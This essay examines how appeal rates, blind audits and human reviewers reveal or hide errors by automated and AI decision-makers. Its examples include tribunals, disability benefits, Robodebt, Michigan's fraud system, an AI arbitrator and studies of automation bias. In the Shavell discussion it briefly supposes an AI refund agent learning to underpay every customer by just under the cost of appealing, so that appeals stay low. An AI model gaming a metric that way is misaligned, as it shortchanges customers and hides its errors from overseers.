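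Very few motorists seem to appeal to the tribunal after the council rejects their complaints. Southend City Council's *Annual parking report 2022/23* lists 115 appeals, or less than 0.2% of the 61,920 penalties the council issued that year. About one in three penalties draws a complaint, so the tribunal's figures alone understate how often people in Southend dispute parking penalties.

### China's internet courts

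China opened an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017 and others in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. Judges there decide disputes over matters such as online shopping and copyright, and the parties can file documents and attend hearings online. In 2019 China's Supreme People's Court reported that parties had appealed about 2% of the internet courts' first judgments and accepted the rest.

The 2% appeal rate in these Chinese courts is close to the CRT's rate of judicial review, even though a Chinese appeal court can reconsider the facts as well as the law. If ease of appeal were all that mattered, the Chinese rate should have been higher. But the figure covers only the courts' first years and comes from the head of the same court system. China also doesn't allow appeals in some small claims. If the figure includes those cases, the rate among people who could appeal was higher than 2%.

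### Why uptake differs so much

The table puts the different rates side by side.

| Decision | Way of challenging it | Year | Challenges per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking penalties in Southend | Informal challenge to the council | 2024–25 | 32 |
| CRT final decisions in small claims | Notice of objection | 2019/20 | 15 |
| Traffic penalties in Devon | Informal challenge to the council | 2024–25 | 13 |
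| CRT default and non-compliance decisions | Request to cancel | 2024/25 | 8 |
| CRT final decisions | Judicial review | 2024/25 | 2 |
| Judgments of Chinese internet courts | Appeal to a higher court | 2019 | 2 |
| Traffic penalties in London | Appeal to a tribunal | 2024–25 | 0.5 |
| Traffic penalties in the rest of England and in Wales | Appeal to a tribunal | 2025–26 | 0.25 |

Part of the difference comes from who receives the decisions. Many motorists know they parked illegally and have nothing to dispute. People who get a final decision from the CRT have already turned down several chances to settle, so they are probably unusually determined. That makes it more surprising that only 2% of them go to court.

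The other 98% are not necessarily content. In the CRT's participant survey, 80% of respondents said the CRT had treated them fairly, and 20% did not. The survey is weak evidence because only 4% of those invited replied, most respondents were applicants, and those whose cases went to a final decision got the survey before they knew the result.

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal charges nothing and has the lowest uptake in the table, so removing the fee is not enough to produce many appeals. The number of steps seems to matter more. A motorist has to write to the council, wait for a rejection and then appeal to the tribunal, and many people stop at each stage. Most procedures near the top of the table require only one message or form.

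How often customers complain makes a large difference to the refund desk's break-even stake. Suppose the retailer repays 90% of the loss to any wrongly refused customer who complains. If 15% of those customers complain, the recovery share is 13.5% and the break-even stake is about $1,450. If 2% complain, it is about $1,270, hardly more than the $1,250 that applies with no appeals. These figures are pessimistic, because wronged customers probably complain more often than the average person who receives a decision. But a retailer that makes customers write to head office shouldn't assume a 30% complaint rate.

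People seem more willing to go to court when more money is involved. In the three years to March 2025, there were 8 judicial reviews for the CRT's 117 final decisions about vehicle injuries (7%), where the limit is $50,000, and 47 for its 2,930 small claims decisions (1.6%). Eight cases are not many, and an insurer may have filed some of them. Nobody sought judicial review of the CRT's 69 decisions about accident benefits, so the type of dispute must matter too.

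Traffic penalties show a similar pattern. Motorists appealed against 0.16% of parking penalties in England but 0.84% of penalties in clean air zones, where drivers of more polluting vehicles must pay a charge. Someone who doesn't know about a road charge can get penalties for several journeys before finding out. In 2025–26, for instance, motorists challenged 8,311 penalties from the Dartford river crossing in 2,390 appeals.

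Discounts for paying quickly give people a good reason to pay a penalty even if they think it was wrong. Southend charges £70 for a more serious parking penalty but accepts £35 from anyone who pays within 14 days. A motorist who goes to the tribunal has usually lost that discount. With a 36% chance of winning, which is about the share of parking appeals that succeed, a motorist who appeals will pay £45 on average. Paying £35 immediately is cheaper and takes less time. Appealing saves money on average only if the chance of winning is above 50%. A retailer that offers a customer $40 at once to drop an $80 claim creates the same incentive.

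Deadlines and rules can prevent people from challenging a decision. In London, a motorist has 28 days to object to the authority and, if it rejects the objection, another 28 days to appeal, according to London Tribunals. Missing a deadline can end the case. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal declined to register 1,367 appeals in 2025–26 because they came at the wrong time, came from the wrong person or lacked necessary information, although it gives reasons so that people can try again. Adjudicators also cannot take mitigating circumstances into account, so a driver who stopped illegally because of a family emergency may have no ground of appeal. The tribunal accepts that this limit is not intuitive.

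People can't use an appeal they don't know about or don't understand. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's website explaining important past cases attracted only 8,000 users in its first two years, while authorities issue about 14 million penalties a year.

Appeals about clean air zones and road charges fell, and the tribunal suggests this was because motorists had got to know the schemes. Clean air zone penalties also fell, by 21%, while the share that motorists appealed rose slightly, from 0.81% to 0.84%. Familiarity may have helped drivers avoid penalties, but it doesn't seem to have made those who got one less likely to appeal.

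Someone who never responded to a claim is in a poor position to challenge the result. The Civil Resolution Tribunal has reduced default and non-compliance decisions from 39% of small claims in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25, partly by changing its rules on delivering notices. Such decisions are still common. In one month in mid-2026, the tribunal made 190 of them in small claims, compared with 104 final decisions.

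Some of these respondents presumably know they owe the money and see no point in replying. Others never got the notice, and the high success rate of requests to cancel shows that the CRT often accepts this explanation. But only people who find out about the decision can ask to cancel it. An AI agent could create the same problem by refusing every refund claim where the customer doesn't send a photograph within a week. If the request for a photograph went to an old email address, the refusal will probably go there too, and the customer will miss the chance to reply and the chance to appeal.

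## What appeals reveal about errors, and what they miss

Appeals cover only the decisions that people chose to challenge, so a retailer can't conclude that its agent rarely makes mistakes just because few people appeal and most of the refusals they appeal are upheld. The retailer also needs to know how often people challenge a wrong decision, and it can't learn that from the appeals themselves.

### From appeals to an error rate

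Let u be the appeal uptake and v the reversal rate. Then u × v is the share of all decisions that people challenged and got changed. If appeals always reach the right answer, these are exactly the wrong decisions that people challenged. Let p be the error rate, as before, and k the chance that someone challenges a wrong decision. Then u × v equals p × k, so:

p = u × v / k

If people appeal 2% of decisions and 30% of those appeals succeed, appeals reverse 0.6% of all decisions. The error rate is then 1.2% if people challenge half of the wrong decisions, but 12% if they challenge one in twenty. At the refund desk, if a review costs $15 and catches 60% of errors, and nothing is recovered later, the break-even stake would be about $2,080 at the lower error rate and $208 at the higher one.

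Without information about k, the appeal figures show only that the error rate is between 0.6%, if every unchallenged decision was right, and 98.6%, if every one was wrong.

Uptake and the reversal rate can also change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose the retailer replaces a long appeal form with a single button. Uptake rises to 6% and the reversal rate falls to 15%, because more people with weak cases appeal. If customers now challenge 75% of wrong decisions instead of half, the error rate is still 1.2%.

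Appeals are not always right, of course. Let s be the share of wrong decisions that appeal reviewers correct, and m the share of right decisions that they mistakenly change. The formula becomes:

p = u × (v − m) / (k × (s − m))

The table applies it to the same 2% uptake and 30% reversal rate.

| Accuracy of appeals | Error rate if people challenge half of wrong decisions | Error rate if they challenge one in twenty |
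|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.2% | 12% |
| Miss 20% of errors | 1.5% | 15% |
| Miss 20% of errors and change 10% of right decisions | 1.1% | 11% |
| Miss 20% of errors and change 20% of right decisions | 0.7% | 7% |

The two kinds of appeal mistake partly cancel out, so in these examples they matter much less than k does, unless the appeal body often changes right decisions. If it changes 30% of right decisions, it would produce a 30% reversal rate even if the first decisions contained no errors.

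### Shavell's case for relying on appeals

The best-known economic defence of appeals depends on k being high. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that the losing side often knows whether a decision was wrong. An appeals process uses this knowledge at low cost because the higher court hears only the cases that people bring to it, whereas spending more on first decisions adds expense to every case.

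Suppose the agent refuses a customer's $500 claim, and appealing would take $100 worth of the customer's time. If the refusal was wrong, the customer has an 80% chance of winning, which is worth $400, so they appeal. If it was right, they have a 10% chance, worth $50, so they don't. If 100 of 10,000 claims were wrongly refused, reviewers would see only those 100. Spending $150 to review each one would still cost a tenth as much as having clerks check every claim for $15.

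With these numbers, appeals separate wrongly refused customers from rightly refused ones only for claims between $125 and $1,000. Even a wrongly refused customer loses by appealing over a claim below $125, while a rightly refused customer gains by appealing over one above $1,000. A retailer could therefore see no appeals against small refusals and many against large ones, even if the agent's error rate is the same for both.

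Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995) made two objections to Shavell's model. First, the model lets people choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach the first court as given. Schwartz argued that this understates what a better first court could achieve, presumably because an accurate court would discourage some bad cases from starting. Second, if only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every decision without reading the file. But then everyone who lost has a reason to appeal, so appeals no longer come only from people who were wronged.

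Shavell answered that the rules should forbid judges to draw this inference. Schwartz thought judges would have no reason to obey such a rule once a case was in front of them. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell stood by the assumption that judges decide only on what happened at trial. A retailer can enforce that assumption more easily than a court, by mixing appealed claims with unappealed ones and not telling the reviewer which are which.

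Appeals may also change how carefully people make the first decision. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, modelled criminal trials and found that appeals can either increase or reduce that care. A judge who fears the embarrassment of a reversal takes more care, but one who mainly wants the final outcome to be right may take less, because somebody else will catch the mistake.

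A later model shows why a lack of appeals may not mean that decisions are accurate. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) considers a decision-maker who prefers a different answer from the correct one and can predict when people will appeal. An appeal costs each side an amount c, so the decision-maker can move away from the correct answer by up to c without provoking one. In the basic model nobody appeals, yet every decision is at least slightly wrong. If a customer is owed $500 and appealing costs $100, an agent could pay $400 every time and never face an appeal. An AI agent trained to keep appeals low might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

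Shavell nonetheless concludes that appeals improve decisions in this model, because without them the decision-maker could stray further. He also compares them with random monitoring, which costs money even when it finds nothing. But appeals work less well when only one side can bring them. His example is US Social Security, where nobody appeals against an award that is too generous. Nobody appeals against a mistaken refund either, so k is close to zero for those errors.

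### Disability benefits in England and Wales

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides each claim, usually after an assessment by a health professional. A claimant who disagrees must ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which a different DWP official reviews the decision, before they can appeal to an independent tribunal.

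DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions that the department made after assessments between 2021 and 2025. Tribunals overturned about 3% of these decisions at a hearing, but claimants won 65% of the hearings. Defenders of the system tend to quote the first figure and critics the second, but both are correct. In a March 2025 answer on PIP appeals, published by Parallel Parliament, the minister gave similar figures for a slightly earlier period and added that only 4% of initial decisions had reached a hearing.

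The table turns DWP's percentages into approximate numbers for every 1,000 initial decisions.

| Stage | Per 1,000 initial decisions |
|---|---|
| Claimant asks for reconsideration | 200 |
| DWP changes the award at reconsideration | 30 |
| Claimant appeals to the tribunal | 70 |
| DWP concedes before the hearing | 13 |
| Tribunal overturns the decision at a hearing | 30 |

As with the competing figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, neither the 65% nor the 3% is the error rate. The people at a hearing are a small and unusual group, because DWP has turned them down twice and has not conceded. The 3% leaves out everyone who gave up or won earlier. More than half of the initial decisions were awards, and many of those claimants had no reason to appeal.

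Counting changes at every stage raises the total from 3% to about 7%, although this may count a few people twice because they won something at reconsideration and more at the tribunal. If all these changes were right, and half of the people with a wrong decision persisted until somebody corrected it, the error rate would be about 14%. If only one in five persisted, it would be 35%.

*The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* (Latimer, Shah and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of changed decisions in 2019/20 much higher, at one in five. That is probably too high for initial decisions, because the reconsiderations counted seem to include challenges to later reviews of existing awards.

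DWP conceded 45% of appeals against those reviews before the hearing, compared with 19% of appeals against initial decisions. About 4% of reviews led to an appeal, so DWP conceded on nearly 2% of all reviews, while tribunals overturned 1% at a hearing. Counting only hearings would therefore miss most of the decisions that changed after an appeal. A concession doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because the claimant may have sent new evidence, but the decision shouldn't be counted as correct either.

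Some disputes end before they enter the figures. CPAG's *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024* (2024), from a charity that campaigns against child poverty, describes "explanation calls" in which a DWP official repeats the reasons for a benefit decision and asks whether the claimant will now accept it. If the claimant says yes, DWP doesn't register a reconsideration. The claimant generally gets nothing in writing and isn't told about their appeal rights.

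### Was the first decision wrong on the evidence?

A tribunal may overturn a decision because it has evidence that the official didn't have. In 2016 a minister said that new evidence at the hearing was the leading reason in 75% of the recorded PIP reversals, according to UKPOL's *Madeleine Moon* (2016). On that account, many of the original decisions were reasonable when officials made them.

This explanation has become weaker. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024) reproduces DWP's later breakdown, which gives one main reason for each reversal:

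| Main reason for the reversal | 2014 | 2019 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| The claimant's spoken evidence | 75% | 43% | 37% |
| A different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 6% |

By 2023, most reversals came from tribunals that reached a different conclusion from much the same facts. New documents, which a claimant could fairly have been expected to send earlier, had almost disappeared as a reason for reversal. DWP warns that these figures are unpublished and that a single reason may not give the full story.

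Decisions overturned on spoken evidence are harder to classify. The official may have judged the file correctly, but the file was incomplete because nobody had asked the right questions. A stakes threshold should reflect the outcome, since a disabled person wrongly denied money suffers the same loss whether the official misread the file or never had the facts. The difference matters for improving the decision-maker, because a better model won't help if the missing fact was never in the file.

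### The people who stop

Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, estimate that 30–40% of people who ask for reconsideration lose and never appeal. They point out that nobody knows how these people would have done at a tribunal. Some presumably had weak cases, as Shavell's model predicts.

Others stopped for different reasons. Disability Rights UK reports DWP research on people who didn't appeal after an unsuccessful reconsideration. The main reason, given by 37%, was that an appeal would be too stressful. Another 20% didn't expect the award to change, and 20% said they were too unwell. Only the expectation that the award wouldn't change has much to do with the strength of the case. The people too unwell to appeal are likely to include some with the strongest claims to a disability benefit. Appeals are also slow, with social security appeals that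 ended between April and June 2026 taking 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 2019–20 and 2025–26, PIP appeals fell by 8% and the success rate fell from 76% to 65%. Rizzotti and Tomlinson also found that applications and the refusal rate both rose. Claimants asked for reconsideration less often (32 times for every 100 decisions, down from 42), and those who lost there were less likely to appeal (44%, down from 52%). DWP may have made better decisions, but claimants may also have been discouraged from challenging them.

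The trend then reversed. Between April and June 2026, the tribunal received 52% more PIP appeals than a year earlier, while claimants' success rate at hearings rose by one percentage point, to 67%. DWP had been refusing a larger share of new claims and had just worked through a large backlog of reconsiderations, so more people could appeal. It seems unlikely that decisions suddenly got bad enough to explain the increase.

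Appeals about special educational needs in England offer rare evidence about decisions that people used to leave unchallenged. Between 2016–17 and 2025–26, appeals rose from 7.7 to 18.1 for every 100 requests for help. The success rate also rose, from 94% to 99%, though it should have fallen if the families who appealed earlier had been the ones with the best cases. This suggests that appeals against many of the unchallenged decisions would also have succeeded. The evidence isn't conclusive, because councils' decisions may have got worse over the decade, and the success rate counts concessions and partial wins. But an organisation can use the same test by making appeals easier for a random group of customers and checking whether the extra appeals succeed.

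### Robodebt

In Australia, hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debt notices before the government admitted the problem. The welfare agency based benefits on people's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office usually recorded income for the whole year. From 2016, an automated system later known as Robodebt compared the two. When a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year.

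Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly received benefits in the second half. Averaging gives them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. The system then calculates that the agency overpaid them. To disprove this, people had to find payslips that could be several years old. Many never replied, and others paid because they assumed the government's figures were right.

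From early 2017, some people won their appeals because members of the administrative tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that the department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its practice. Each successful appeal therefore corrected one debt without fixing the cause. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily learn about them.

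Two test cases in the Federal Court finally made the government address the legality of the debts in 2019. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt of about A$4,000 as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato's lawyers continued her case even though the department had cut her debt from more than A$2,700 to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that her original debt had no valid legal basis. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed a total of about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

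The share of wrong decisions depends on what counts as wrong. In early 2017 the department accepted that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they had supplied more information. That figure came from people who responded. Every debt based on averaging alone was legally invalid, although some of the people with those debts probably did owe something. Nobody has worked out how much each person owed.

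### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its past decisions, so its error rate is much better known. Its computer system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. It checked for differences between claimants' and employers' reports, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings over weeks in which they hadn't worked, much as Robodebt did.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. Someone who didn't reply within ten days could receive a default decision of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first heard of the accusation when the agency took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had passed.

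Legal aid lawyers noticed the same pattern in one client after another, and local reporters and state auditors also investigated. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud decisions in 2015, the year claimants sued in federal court, and finished reviewing the old cases in 2017. About 85% of the 40,195 fraud decisions the computer made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Overall, about 70% of the nearly 63,000 accusations were wrong.

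"Wrong" here means that the agency should not have found fraud. Some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The agency was also reviewing its own work under legal pressure. Even so, the accusations had continued for almost two years although the appeals system was open throughout.

In both countries, the people most likely to be wronged were the least likely to answer because they had moved house, found work or thrown away their records, and this probably kept k low.

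### Deciding a random sample again

An organisation can measure errors without waiting for complaints by auditing a random sample of decisions. Someone independent decides each sampled case again, and the organisation compares the results. The sample has to come from all decisions, including payments, refusals, default decisions and cases that nobody challenged. The reviewer should not see the original decision or the agent's reasons and stated confidence, because people who see an answer tend to agree with it. The reviewer also shouldn't know whether the customer appealed.

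Leaving a group out of the sample can hide the most serious mistakes. In its 2019–20 accounts, DWP estimated PIP underpayments at 3.8% of spending, the highest rate among the major benefits, as Latimer and colleagues note. But such estimates come from checks on people who already receive the benefit, so they exclude anyone DWP wrongly refused altogether.

The auditor also needs more than the original file. An auditor who applied Robodebt's method to the same averaged incomes would have confirmed nearly every debt. An audit of the same file measures how well the agent handled the information it had. To find out whether the outcome was right, the auditor has to contact some of the people affected, ask for payslips or check that a notice went to the correct address. This costs more, so a retailer might do it for only part of the sample.

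Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of claims wrong and the auditor independently gets 3% wrong. They will disagree on about 4.9% of claims. If the retailer counts every disagreement as the agent's error, its estimate of the agent's error rate will be more than double the true rate.

A second auditor who decides the same claims separately can help to correct for this. If the two auditors are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree with each other on about 5.8% of claims, which implies that each is wrong about 3% of the time. With D as the share of claims on which the agent and an auditor disagree, and a as the auditor's error rate, the agent's error rate is:

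p = (D − a) / (1 − 2a)

This gives 2% again, provided that the agent and the auditors don't share a misreading of the policy.

Experts can disagree far more than this when a decision requires judgement. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 23% of them. A third committee could not have settled which was right, because there is no agreed fact about whether a borderline paper deserves a place. Some of the PIP tribunals that reached a different conclusion on the same facts may have been in a similar position.

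For some refund claims, the retailer can check the agent's decision against a fact, such as whether the courier delivered the parcel. For others, such as those that depend on whether a torn seam is a defect or ordinary wear, it can only compare how often the agent disagrees with its experts to how often the experts disagree with each other. If the agent differs from each expert on 6% of these claims and the experts differ from each other just as often, the audit gives no reason to think that the agent is worse than they are. It also can't establish that the agent or any of the experts is right 94% of the time.

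## How often AI decision-makers err and human reviewers catch it

The rates in the refund example were assumed: the agent got 2% of claims wrong, and clerks caught 60% of those errors and wrongly overturned at most 1% of correct decisions. Researchers have measured similar rates for judges, radiologists and other professionals. In some of the best-known experiments, people caught well under 60% of a machine's mistakes. For real AI decision-makers, the most useful figures are often unpublished.

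### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which both sides agree to accept the decision of a neutral person. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, began offering cases in which an AI system drafts that decision, called an award. Both sides have to agree to use the system, and otherwise they get an ordinary arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

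1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The system produces a timeline and a summary of the whole case, and the parties can comment on them.
4. A human arbitrator edits the system's summary of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them.
5. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

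The system has no authority to decide, because nothing takes effect until a person signs. In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, technology chief Diana Didia explains that the system proposes outcomes for arbitrators to validate, while ordinary summarising tools leave the whole judgement to the arbitrator.

The AAA started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone, so the system never had to judge whether a witness was telling the truth. The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the training data included more than 1,500 construction awards, which the AAA supplemented with examples labelled by experts. An article in Law360 (2025) gives the number as about 1,400 documents-only cases.

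Few parties seem to have used the AAA's AI arbitrator at first. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to using it. By late 2026 the AAA had extended it to commercial disputes, but still only those with two parties and no hearing.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed nearly the same numbers to "early testing" before the launch. The time savings also don't fit well with another AAA projection, reported by Akin Gump, that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a reduction of 40–50%.

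There are no published figures for the system's accuracy or for how often arbitrators change the outcome of its drafts. According to the American Arbitration Association's slides *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), the association tested the system against completed cases and reviews the changes that arbitrators make to its work. Its benchmark is "human parity". The association must therefore have some idea of how often the system reached the same result as the original arbitrator, and it could count the drafts whose outcome arbitrators changed.

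Those two numbers would help, but they wouldn't measure how often the system errs or how often arbitrators catch its errors. If the system agrees with an old award, it has decided as one arbitrator did, and that arbitrator may have been wrong. An arbitrator who changes 5% of drafts might be catching nearly every error or only a few, and some of the changes might be mistakes. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a blind audit of a random sample, like the one suggested for the refund desk.

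The parties can correct a misread invoice, but they never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in the reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton says US courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, but generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that even an invented citation would be enough to overturn one. Courts can therefore reverse almost no ordinary legal errors, which makes the arbitrator's catch rate unusually important.

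Critics worry that human reviewers will catch few of the AI's errors. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output, and that people in this position tend to accept even its wrong conclusions. The American Arbitration Association's opinion piece *The AI Arbitrator* replies that arbitrators will know they are part of an important experiment and will be extra vigilant. They may be for the first fifty cases, but it's hard to see why their vigilance would last through thousands more.

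Courts have begun to see disputes over arbitrators' reliance on AI. A plaintiff named LaPaglia accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a case against the games company Valve, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian decision, however, set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contains no obvious sign, such as an invented case.

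At least one company wants to replace human arbitrators with AI. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus, which would decide disputes for a flat $10,000, compared with a typical $100,000. They say it already performs as well as human arbitrators. Because they are selling it, a buyer should ask for a test on cases chosen by someone else.

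### Giving a model and a judge the same case

Some researchers have given language models cases that human judges had already decided in an experiment. The best-known studies are by Shivam Saran and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had considered a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

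OpenAI's GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Law students in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it act more like the judges, but this didn't work.

Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a dispute over which state's law should apply when a driver gives a friend a lift and injures them in an accident. Lawtee writes in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that the cases varied in how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

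Whether this makes GPT-5 the more accurate judge depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran used the original experiment's definition, which counts any departure from the law as an error. They accept that this can be unfair to the judges, because a flexible standard gives them some discretion, and using that discretion isn't lawless.

Posner himself doubts that stricter rule-following makes a better judge. In a 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that the models decide cases the way law students do and asked whether the audience would want students as judges. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and may leave out what actually influenced the judge.

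This defence works better for the judges in the first study than for those in the second. A judge who goes easier on a sympathetic defendant may be showing mercy, though another defendant with the same legal case gets less of it. In the car accident case, judges also gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

A retailer has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure how often an AI agent makes one. Suppose its policy allows returns for 30 days, and a customer who has been in hospital asks for a refund on day 31. Refusing is correct if the retailer wants the deadline enforced, but it is an error if any sensible manager would have paid. Two honest auditors could therefore report quite different error rates for the same agent.

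Neither experiment provides an error rate for a normal caseload. Each used variations on one case, with tidy facts and the relevant law supplied. The original experiments were also public before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included descriptions of them.

Models did much worse on some broader tests in 2025. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. They averaged 72% on factual correctness and below 40% on legal reasoning. Current models would probably score much higher, but one examiner's remark that a model's answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" may stay relevant for longer than the scores.

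Polished writing makes a reviewer's job harder. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human ones on several important dimensions, and often thought a person had written the drafts by Claude 3, an Anthropic model from 2024. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and people scored how comprehensive the models' reasoning was. Across 60 scored answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. An arbitrator who approves a draft because it is thorough may therefore be relying on a quality that barely indicates whether the draft is right.

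### Consistency and accuracy

If a question has one right answer, a model that gives different answers to it must be wrong some of the time. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme measured this inconsistency in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each asking which of two parties should win, and put every question to each model 20 times with the settings that should make its output most predictable. GPT-4o's answer varied on 43% of the questions, compared with about 50% for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 11% for Claude 3.5.

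These models are now old, and the questions were difficult and had divided real litigants. But the models differed enough that an organisation should run this test on its own system. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer as much as repeating it can. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, found in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation changed a lot with the phrasing of the question and the choice of model. At the refund desk, two customers with the same faulty kettle could get different answers because one writes "broken" and the other "defective".

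The opposite problem is that models agree with each other too much. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to legal questions were tightly clustered, while people's varied widely. On most of the questions where models leaned a different way from people, the difference was fairly small, but on four it was extreme. On one, about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of all possible pairings.

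Low variation between models' answers is good if the answers are correct, but if the models share a mistake, a second model may be a poor check on the first. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used three models to grade legal reasoning, and all three ranked the tested set-ups in the same order on every criterion. But they agreed with each other more than with the human graders.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks testing of legal AI systems is still weak. In Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, he complains that people know surprisingly little about what kinds of mistakes these systems make and how likely those mistakes are.

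### What reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Students monitored the same gauges either with or without a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

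Professionals can do even worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into standard risk categories. The researchers gave them a suggested category for each scan, presented as the output of an AI system, and deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The study measured both rates that the formula needs, the catch rate (how often radiologists chose the right category after a wrong suggestion) and the wrongful override rate (how often they chose a wrong category after a correct suggestion).

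The last column of the table gives the AI error rate below which review adds more errors than it removes, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Review adds errors if the AI's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund clerks (assumed) | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
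| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |

These results exaggerate how badly human review performs. Choosing between neighbouring risk categories is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the "errors" are ordinary disagreements between radiologists. A clerk who must take a deliberate step to overturn a decision will probably do so less often than a radiologist who fills in a category for every scan. Still, 1% looks optimistic for any task that requires judgement. The catch rate also depended heavily on experience, so a retailer that assigns reviews to its newest clerks can expect them to miss more errors.

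Evidence from US courts suggests that many human overrides make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. When they did, 90% of the judges predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% predicted it more accurately. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. Averages hide this difference between judges, but an organisation that tracked each reviewer's accuracy could send difficult cases to the good ones.

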